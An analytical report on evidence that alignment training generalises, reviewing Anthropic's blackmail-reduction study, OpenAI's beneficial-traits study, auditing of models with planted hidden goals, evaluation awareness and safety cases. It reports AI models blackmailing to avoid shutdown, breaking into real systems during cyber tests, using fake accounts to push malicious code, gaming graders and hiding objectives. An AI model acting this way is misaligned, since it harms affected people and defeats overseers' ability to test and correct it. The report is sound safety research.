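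The result means that the answers in a training set do not fully describe the training signal, because the same insecure programs can teach general malice or obedience to an unusual request, depending on a sentence in the prompt. An inoculated model may also still behave badly for anyone who makes a similar request. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, the models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test their models with prompts like those used in training as well as with ordinary ones.

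### How far ahead prediction reaches

Researchers can now forecast the preferences of small maze agents before training them, if they know which features matter and have calibrated the method on similar agents. For language models, they can make useful but rough forecasts about one round of fine-tuning. They can estimate which traits it will change by first trying a system prompt or training another model, and which questions will bring out harmful answers by comparing those questions with the training data. No published method predicts the combined result of all the stages that produce a leading commercial model, each of which changes the starting point for the next.

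A trial on another model is the best of these methods, but it can give false reassurance. The models in the study by Hunter and colleagues had similar side effects, but 10 of the 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not consistently develop the misalignment that appeared in GPT-4o. A company that trained one of those 10 on the insecure code as a test might have concluded that it was safe to train GPT-4o on the same code. In the same paper, models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more, which would make a weakly aligned model a poor stand-in for a carefully trained one. That pattern may only reflect how sensitive the models were to fine-tuning of any kind.

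The successful forecasts also concern behaviour, measured on objects, traits or topics that the researchers had chosen in advance. They can support a generalisation claim about those traits, but they give little support to a motivation claim, because two models with different aims can produce the same measurements. Hunter and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the new training data look harmless.

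## How well do two recent laboratory studies support the step?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study in which training data improved a model's behaviour in situations that looked very different from the data. Most alignment proposals only argue that training will produce the intended concept, but Anthropic and OpenAI trained models and checked the results with tests they had kept out of training. In both studies, the evidence is much better for the weaker claims than for the stronger ones.

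### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by harming someone. In the best-known one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man carrying out the shutdown is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of its later work on the problem, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The full study is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

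Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour, but concluded that the safety training had not covered it. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools, for example to send an email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

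Their main claim, which they describe as an overall impression, is that "teaching the principles underlying aligned behavior can be more effective" than demonstrations alone. This is a claim about generalisation, because it compares how well two kinds of training carry over to new situations. Near the end of the study they go further, writing that demonstrations are insufficient and "the model must learn why that behavior makes sense". Better behaviour is not enough to establish this stronger claim, because it concerns what the model has learned as well as how it acts.

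### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios much like their three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not use the unethical method, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

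The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

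In the third kind of data, a user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude wrote both the requests and the answers. Another instance of Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

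| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, ordinary responses, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, responses with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the requests | 2% |
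| Advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

The advice data therefore worked as well as a near-test set 28 times as large. This is good evidence of generalisation, because in the training data Claude only talks to a user, while in the tests it acts on its own with tools. Anthropic also published the blackmail scenario after the model's pretraining ended, so the scenario could not have been in the pretraining data. The advice-trained model had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where the near-test data had brought no improvement. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues limited several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the differences.

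The advice data resembled the tests more closely in moral content than in format. The process for writing the data began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. In an example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a figure and says that the people responsible should decide. A model could learn the rule "leave important decisions to people" from answers like this. That rule also gives the right result in the blackmail scenario, where the company's leaders have approved the shutdown.

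### Does the model learn the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the advice data work because they teach "ethical reasoning, not just correct answers". Their best evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a process to see what it contributes. When the answers were not rewritten, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so the rewriting matters.

It is less clear what the rewriting changed. Claude had written the original answers under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they probably contained some ethical reasoning already. A rewrite could give better reasons, but it could also change the advice, make the answer firmer about human oversight, suggest more legitimate alternatives or alter the tone. These would all change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Adding an instruction also brought the rate down to 3% with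 near-test scenarios, but did very little with the advice data when the answers weren't rewritten. If better reasons were the main cause of the improvement, we would need to explain why the instruction produced them in only one of the two cases.

The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem. The short account describes the better responses as rewritten "to also include deliberation of the model's values and ethics", which makes it sound as if only the reasons were added. In the full study, they are new responses that the model produced under different instructions. Kutasov and colleagues print an excerpt of each kind. In the excerpt that isn't from the better responses, an AI that inspects boats for damage refuses to sabotage a competitor because sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks, but most of the response is about how dangerous the competitor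 is. The excerpt from the better responses has more about honesty, rules and proper channels. Training on responses like this one might help because it teaches the model to take its assigned goal less seriously.

Other changes reduced misbehaviour without adding reasons. It fell further when the researchers trained on highly aligned responses and kept an instruction to "stop at nothing" in the prompts. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the tests. This supports their view that the original safety training was too narrow, and suggests that broader coverage can produce some of the improvement they attribute to reasons.

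A later Anthropic experiment gives another reason for caution. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to find ways of aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released model. The method used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. These examples seem unlikely to have taught the model much ethical reasoning, so a large rise in alignment scores is weak evidence that a model has learned any. However, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some of their improvements survived reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did not test for the templates.

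After training on the advice data, the model's responses to the blackmail scenario looked more thoughtful. In one, it works through five options and decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders have the right to change its priorities. The model may have reached its decision by this reasoning, or it may have learned to write a kind of explanation that usually ends in the right choice. The researchers turned off the model's private reasoning in these datasets, so by "reasoning" they mean the explanation that a user sees. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that such an explanation can differ from the calculation that produced the answer.

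### Teaching Claude about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution directly, using synthetic documents. A language model writes documents such as articles, textbook passages and podcast transcripts, all consistent with some set of facts. Developers then train another model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a similar technique to instil beliefs about values.

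The method is good at changing what a model treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that documents work best when they state the facts directly and do not contradict each other. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained each of 25 models on 10,000 documents about a single invented fact. When challenged with arguments, these models held on to the belief better than a model that had learned to accept whatever facts its prompt contained.

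A model can believe that Claude is honest without being honest itself, so Kutasov and colleagues had to check for effects on behaviour. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small set of general conversations. The trained model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. These rates are higher than Sonnet 4's because the models had much less safety training. The stories were not about blackmail, and many only showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly. In a smaller model, the advantage from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

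This is a striking example of generalisation, but the researchers do not know what caused it. They wrote stories about AIs with good "mental health", but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. When they turned the documents into questions and answers, models learned the constitution's contents less well. Their explanation is that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation might teach only that the assistant makes things up about the topic. The two formats differed less on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour.

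Kutasov and colleagues recognise that a model may memorise the constitution without "internalizing" it. They conclude that the model is "somewhat internalizing the content" because the models that remembered the constitution best also gave the best answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed least. But these models had trained on different amounts of text and different mixtures of documents. More text could improve a model's memory of the constitution and separately reduce blackmail, for example by exposing the model to more stories about good AIs. The correlation would then be high even if the model's memory of the constitution had no effect on its behaviour.

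The study also contains evidence that factual recall can improve without scores on the open-ended questions improving. Reinforcement learning had this effect, and the authors say they do not understand why. A better test of internalising would compare models that had read the same amount of text but remembered different amounts of it, or would causally intervene on whatever the model had learned about the constitution.

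Kutasov and colleagues found a more direct problem when they asked the same questions in two ways. The models gave answers that fitted the constitution better when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, and training on good answers to difficult questions did not close it. They take this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the Claude persona, which fits the persona selection model. A simpler description is that the model has learned facts about a character called Claude and applies only some of them to itself. The result weakens their case for internalising.

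Evaluation awareness is another rival explanation for the low blackmail rates. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* collects passages on this from Anthropic's report on that model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the blackmail tests, yet the two models remarked at similar rates that they were being tested. The advice data avoid the most obvious version of this problem because they don't look like the tests. However, a model that gets better at noticing ethically loaded situations might also get better at noticing tests, since most alignment tests are ethically loaded.

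### Rewarding beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI released *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues that used rewards instead of written examples. A language model generated realistic conversations in 12 subject areas to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer.

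In one conversation, a manager has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants brighter lights on 620 working robots, which requires new software. The criteria favour an answer that avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearance. If the manager goes ahead, the update should start with a few robots that are charging and be reversible.

The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard data for reinforcement learning. For the second model, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations like the one about the robots. The second model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the second model did significantly worse on three.

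Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that rewarding beneficial behaviour can "produce models that are more robustly aligned with human flourishing". As a statement about behaviour, this is a generalisation claim. They also suggest an explanation, which is that good behaviour depends on broad traits of the model instead of separate habits for separate tasks. That is closer to a representation claim. They tested several other explanations:

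| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The training covered the same subjects as the tests | Train on health conversations only and test on other subjects | Better on 17 of 19 tests, 14 significantly; one significantly worse |
| The new conversations help, whatever the reward | Reward general helpfulness in the same conversations | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests; the original rewards improved 7 |
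| The model just refuses more | Compare only cases where neither model refused | Better on 19 of 20 tests |
| The model recognises tests | Use inputs taken from real use | Better on 14 of 16 tests |

The health experiment is the most impressive. Its two models were trained on identical data for 95% of training, and the only systematic difference was a set of health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Memorising good medical answers would not alone explain this improvement. In a complementary experiment, a model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

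The helpfulness control is also well designed because it separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts, which few studies do. But it does not show that the particular traits mattered, because the original criteria were specific to each conversation and a general reward for helpfulness may have been a less informative signal. Detailed criteria for some unrelated quality might have produced part of the improvement.

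### Traits, or habits that the tests reward

If a single trait lay behind all these results, models that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by ranking 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests, and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of tests. Chance alone would rarely have produced an average above 0.029, so the tests have something in common. But the correlation is weak, and it fell to 0.063 when the researchers allowed for differences in the models' general ability.

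This weak correlation makes an improvement on 44 tests more impressive, because the tests were not all measuring the same thing. It also makes it less likely that one trait, such as "being aligned", explains the improvement, although noisy tests could hide a stronger connection. The training may instead have strengthened several habits, each of which helps on some of the tests. Scores for the trained traits correlated much more strongly than average with some tests, including OpenAI's test of factual accuracy (0.85) and a test of deception (0.84), so success on these two is less surprising.

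Many of the tests could reward habits such as caution. In one example, a user with itchy eyes every spring demands a definite diagnosis. The baseline model says it is hay fever, while the trained model says it is probably hay fever but that it can't diagnose the user for certain. The second answer is better calibrated, but a model that had learned only a hedged, candid style could also have written it. Style can't explain every example, however. When asked to improve a program judged only by a score, the baseline model suggests returning a fixed score without doing the work, while the trained model explains how to build a program that earns the score.

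The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues left out the cases where either model refused, the average improvement was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 tests in this comparison measured traits that the training had rewarded. The improvement on the other 13 averaged 0.061. Scores barely changed on a test of scheming (0.002) and one of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003).

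On those two tests, any improvement came almost entirely from cases where at least one model refused at least part of the request. A model that has learned to decline suspicious tasks has learned something narrower than honesty, even though refusing can be right. A separate analysis of the scheming test is more favourable, because the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, which is more than a ten-point rise in refusals could easily explain.

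The tests based on real use give some reassurance about evaluation awareness, though the average improvement on them was only 3.6 points. The overall average was 9.1 points, so the average on the remaining tests must have been about 11. The gap may exist because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or because ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out the first explanation.

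Their evidence that the improvement is "robust" is uneven. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. This comparison is fair because the two models are similar. They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On a test of general misalignment, the score of the model with beneficial training then fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. But the other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the researchers could not tell whether the smaller drop came from the beneficial rewards or from reinforcement learning in general.

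### What the tests did not cover

Both studies treat success on unfamiliar tests as evidence about unfamiliar situations in general. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified what they were doing.

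In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it considered this too charitable and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most serious case, making it clearer that the systems were real led the model to mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. A model can therefore produce moral reasoning that has little influence on what it does, so such reasoning does not prove that the model has learned why an action is wrong.

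Anthropic had reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, and all the models in these incidents were newer than Haiku 4.5. Its tests before release did not warn of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model designed for long tasks. The company paused internal access to the model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

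The incidents do not refute *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training, and models trained only on demonstrations might have behaved worse. They also warned that their tests cover particular scenarios and can't guarantee safety elsewhere. But a perfect score on one unfamiliar test was a poor predictor of behavior in a different unfamiliar situation.

### The claims they support and the missing experiment

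Each study supports a generalisation claim about the range of situations it tested. OpenAI's study covers a wider range, and its baseline makes the cause of the improvement clearer. Anthropic's study shows more about which features of the data matter, because it compares many versions of the same dataset. Neither study establishes a representation claim, because neither identified a concept inside the network and showed that the model's choices depend on it. They also don't establish a motivation claim, because a model motivated to please its graders could have earned the same scores.

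The most useful next experiment would train models on the same actions with different reasons. For example, two sets of advice, similar in length and tone, could tell users not to blackmail a colleague. One would explain that blackmail would hurt the colleague, and the other that company rules forbid it. A third set would give the same advice without a reason. If reasons matter, the models trained on the first two sets should do better on the existing tests than the model trained on the third.

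The researchers would then need to test both models on a case where the two reasons conflict, such as a company whose rules explicitly allow managers to use private information as leverage. A model that had learned the first reason should still refuse to blackmail anyone, while one that had learned the second might go ahead. If the two models behaved alike, the content of the reasons probably made little difference, and something else about the rewritten answers would have to explain Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues already have a process that can rewrite thousands of answers to given specifications, so the experiment should not be hard to run. Jagadeesh and colleagues could run a version of it by rewarding only the answers that give the assigned reason.

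The same test could also provide some evidence about motivation. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward. If a model trained on the first reason refused to blackmail only when it believed graders would approve of the refusal, it would have learned to use the reason without caring about the colleague.

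## What evidence should such a claim have to meet?

Whether evidence like Anthropic's and OpenAI's is enough depends on which claim a developer needs to make, so the standards proposed here become stricter as the claim becomes stronger. They are this report's own synthesis of published methods and criticisms.

### How much should a passed test count for?

Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to have learned the intended concept or a shortcut, and the model then passes a test. How far this should change their minds depends on how often each concept would lead to a pass:

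odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | intended concept) / P(pass | shortcut)

On an ordinary test, a model with the intended concept might pass 95% of the time and a model with the shortcut 90% of the time. If developers start with even odds between the two, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of the intended concept by 95/90, or about 1.06. Their belief in the intended concept should rise from 50% to only about 51%. On a conflict test, the pass rates might be 90% and 10%, so a pass would move even odds to 9 to 1 and raise the belief to 90%.

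Instead of the shortcut, the rival could be a model that acts well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises the conflict test, it also passes 90% of the time, so the developers' belief should stay at 50%.

| Test | Pass rate, intended concept | Pass rate, rival | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Conflict test | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
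| Conflict test that the rival has an even chance of recognising | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Conflict test that the rival recognises | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Running more ordinary tests is a poor substitute for a conflict test. The developers would need 41 passes in a row to reach 90% even if the results were independent. They are not, because a shortcut that works on one ordinary input usually works on similar ones, so each further pass adds less evidence.

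The starting odds also matter. If the developers had initially thought the shortcut nine times as likely, perhaps because earlier models had learned it, passing the conflict test would only bring them to even odds. A good warrant gives them a reason to start from better odds. Wishful thinking could also raise their starting odds, so they should explain where those odds come from.

All these percentages are invented. In practice, the rival's pass rate is the one developers are least likely to know. They can estimate it by building the rival and testing it, much as Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun with a crude program that only moved right or jumped right.

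### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | Named rival concepts, and predictions written down before training | An explanation written after the results |
| Behaviour | New inputs like those in training, with a more careful check than the training signal | The training score |
| Generalisation | Conflict tests, held-out evaluations, a matched baseline and repeated runs | High scores on more inputs of the same kind |
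| Representation | Causal interventions with controls | A probe that can read the concept |
| Motivation | Tests the model cannot recognise, persistence under further training, and detection methods that have found known hidden goals | The model's own account of its reasons |

The requirement to name rivals comes from Hubinger's training stories. The written predictions respond to Cotra's complaint that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants investigators to test specific hypotheses. Writing a prediction also makes developers decide what they mean by the intended concept, which was unclear for the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line.

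To support a claim about a model's behaviour, researchers only need to test the model on new inputs similar to the training ones, provided they check the answers more carefully than was done in training. The stricter check matters because, in experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval of the model's answers rose after training while their correctness barely changed.

The most important evidence for a generalisation claim is a conflict test, such as moving the coin in CoinRun. Developers also need held-out evaluations, meaning tests that played no part in designing the training. Keeping the test questions out of the training data is not enough, because a team can still fit its method to the test by keeping whichever changes score well on it. If a team tries 20 useless changes to its training, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on the test, there is a 64% chance that at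 least one will.

A matched baseline is a second model that differs only in the training signal under study. Without one, developers cannot tell whether an improvement came from that signal or from training in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a matched baseline in their study of beneficial traits.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same method can produce different results. When Gerigk and colleagues tried to remove a robot model's shortcut, it survived in one of three runs. A few successes are therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable. A method that failed 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in every 20 attempts. For ten successes in a row to be equally likely, the failure rate would have to be about 26%. Companies cannot afford to train their largest model ten times, but they can repeat the experiment on smaller models and say that the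 result may not carry over to the largest.

A claim that a model represents a particular concept needs support from the interventions and controls that researchers use to check what they find inside networks. The intervention should also test a prediction that would differ if the model had learned the closest alternative concept instead of the intended one.

Claims about motivation are the hardest to test. One test is whether good behaviour persists through further training that does not reward it. If a model stops being honest soon after honesty stops earning reward, it may have been aiming at the reward. If it stays honest, that is weaker evidence of good motivation, because a schemer would also try to behave well throughout training. Hidden bad behaviour can also persist, as it did in GPT-4o after training on insecure code and then on good examples.

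### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, limits what any behavioural test can show. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it would be to reveal a problem if there were one. Evaluation awareness may reduce that sensitivity. This is the same uncertainty as the one about the rival's pass rate in the example above.

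A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

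Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed that they were being tested, and better scores are consistent with both explanations.

Experimenters could vary how realistic the test looks and compare the same model's behaviour when it does and does not seem to notice that it is being tested. A model may notice without mentioning it, so they could also look for an internal representation of being tested, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Inputs taken from real use, such as those in OpenAI's study, are harder to recognise as tests. A test with real consequences would be the most realistic, but the AISI incident shows why testers should avoid that. Anthropic notes that internet access is no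 longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Højmark and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about graders. Even if a copy recognised the test, trying to please the graders would make it behave differently from the other copy, and that difference would reveal its motive. The method works less well against a schemer that cares about something other than the grade, because both copies might decide that honesty was safer.

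### Finding a planted goal

Inspection methods also need testing on models with known faults. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic did this with an auditing game, as Olah's team had done with image networks. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade answers. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

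The game tested whether auditors could find an objective known to be there, which an audit of an ordinary model cannot test. But one model and four teams are too few to compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) expanded the idea to 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from demonstrations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then gave every model either milder or stronger training not to admit to it.

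The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model using various tools and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
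| Chat, and a second model that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that examined the network's internal activity were less useful than the best prompting tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

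The best prompting tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. Its advantage over ordinary chat was modest for models trained on demonstrations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. Developers often train models on demonstrations, so the harder cases may more closely resemble accidental faults.

The better method also depended on the behaviour, which the average does not show. With the Petri summaries, the auditor discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Auditors should therefore combine methods. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence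 from noise or did not guess correctly from it.

These figures help show how much a clean audit should reassure developers. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor finds nothing. If the auditor would find such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm, that chance would fall to 30%. With ordinary chat alone, it would fall to 39%. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the auditor might raise false alarms. The results don't show how often that would happen, because every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour.

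### Safety cases

Developers also have to show how their evidence about training supports a decision to use the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea from older industries to advanced AI. Developers first describe the whole system and where it will run, list the outcomes they must prevent, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the system into parts and assess the risk from each part alone and from the parts in combination. The final risk has to fall below a threshold, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of use.

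Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which depend to different degrees on what training taught the model:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to do so without restrictions, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
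- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Inability and control arguments do not need a claim that the model learned honesty. A control argument deliberately assumes that some models will look for the best available way to cause harm. A trustworthiness argument needs at least a generalisation claim, because the model has to keep behaving well after deployment. A deference argument needs the same claim about the advisers.

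Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely more on arguments that AI systems are trustworthy as those systems became more capable, but thought the main ways of supporting such arguments would probably require fundamental research advances. One way is to show that a model is not just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Another is to find out whether the model itself represents its actions as harmless, which is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

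Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system. Evaluators can fail to notice that a safety case leaves out important dangers, a concern also raised after the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A risk case would be a good place to list rival concepts, because its writers would have no reason to prefer a short list. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors withdraw approval when new evidence undermines the original case.

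*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that AISI made them a research topic in 2024. It adds that safety cases for alignment differ considerably from established safety-case practice in other industries. Some of the difference may be unavoidable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional cases depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI lacks. It proposes a template that links each claim to an argument and to a type of evidence, such as experiments, study of how the system works or data from real use. Such a template can show when a claim about a model's motivation rests only on behavioural tests, but researchers would still have to gather the missing evidence.

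### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice, with an internal review and one by METR. Its 186-page August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

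Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, so readers can see how much depends on training. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, without Anthropic's knowledge, is "very unlikely". Four reasons support it: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the current models' training processes, and the alignment assessment of those models. Anthropic treats the training processes as weaker evidence than the alignment assessment, since it thinks they make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", while the assessment makes it "unlikely".

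Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. If each of the four independently divided the odds of misalignment by three, the combined effect would be to divide the odds by 81. But the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. If it made those two reasons worthless, the other two would divide the odds by only nine. The safeguards would only partly make up for this, because Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment.

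In their review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would have produced it even when the risk was higher, just as passing a test is weak evidence that a model learned the intended concept if it would also pass with the other one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

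Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is an expert judgement of a written argument and includes no new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in the companies could join the discussion, and readers could judge the evaluators as well as the models.

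### Applying the standards to one claim

Suppose a company writes, "We reward the model for reporting its own mistakes, so that it learns honesty." The model writes computer programs and adds a report on any mistakes it made. A grader gives it a point for each mistake it correctly reports.

The company can work out before training begins that a model could earn points by making small mistakes on purpose and then reporting them. The grader should therefore score the accuracy of the whole report, including a correct statement that there were no mistakes.

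The company next writes down the rival concepts and what it expects each to do:

| Situation | Honesty | "Report what the grader can find" | "Always confess to something" | "Be honest when tested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake that the grader can find | Reports it | Reports it | Confesses, perhaps to something else | Reports it |
| A mistake that the grader cannot find | Reports it | Keeps quiet | Confesses in vague terms | Reports it |
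| No mistake | Says so | Says so | Confesses anyway | Says so |
| A mistake in what looks like real use | Reports it | Keeps quiet if no grader could find it | Confesses, perhaps to something else | May keep quiet |

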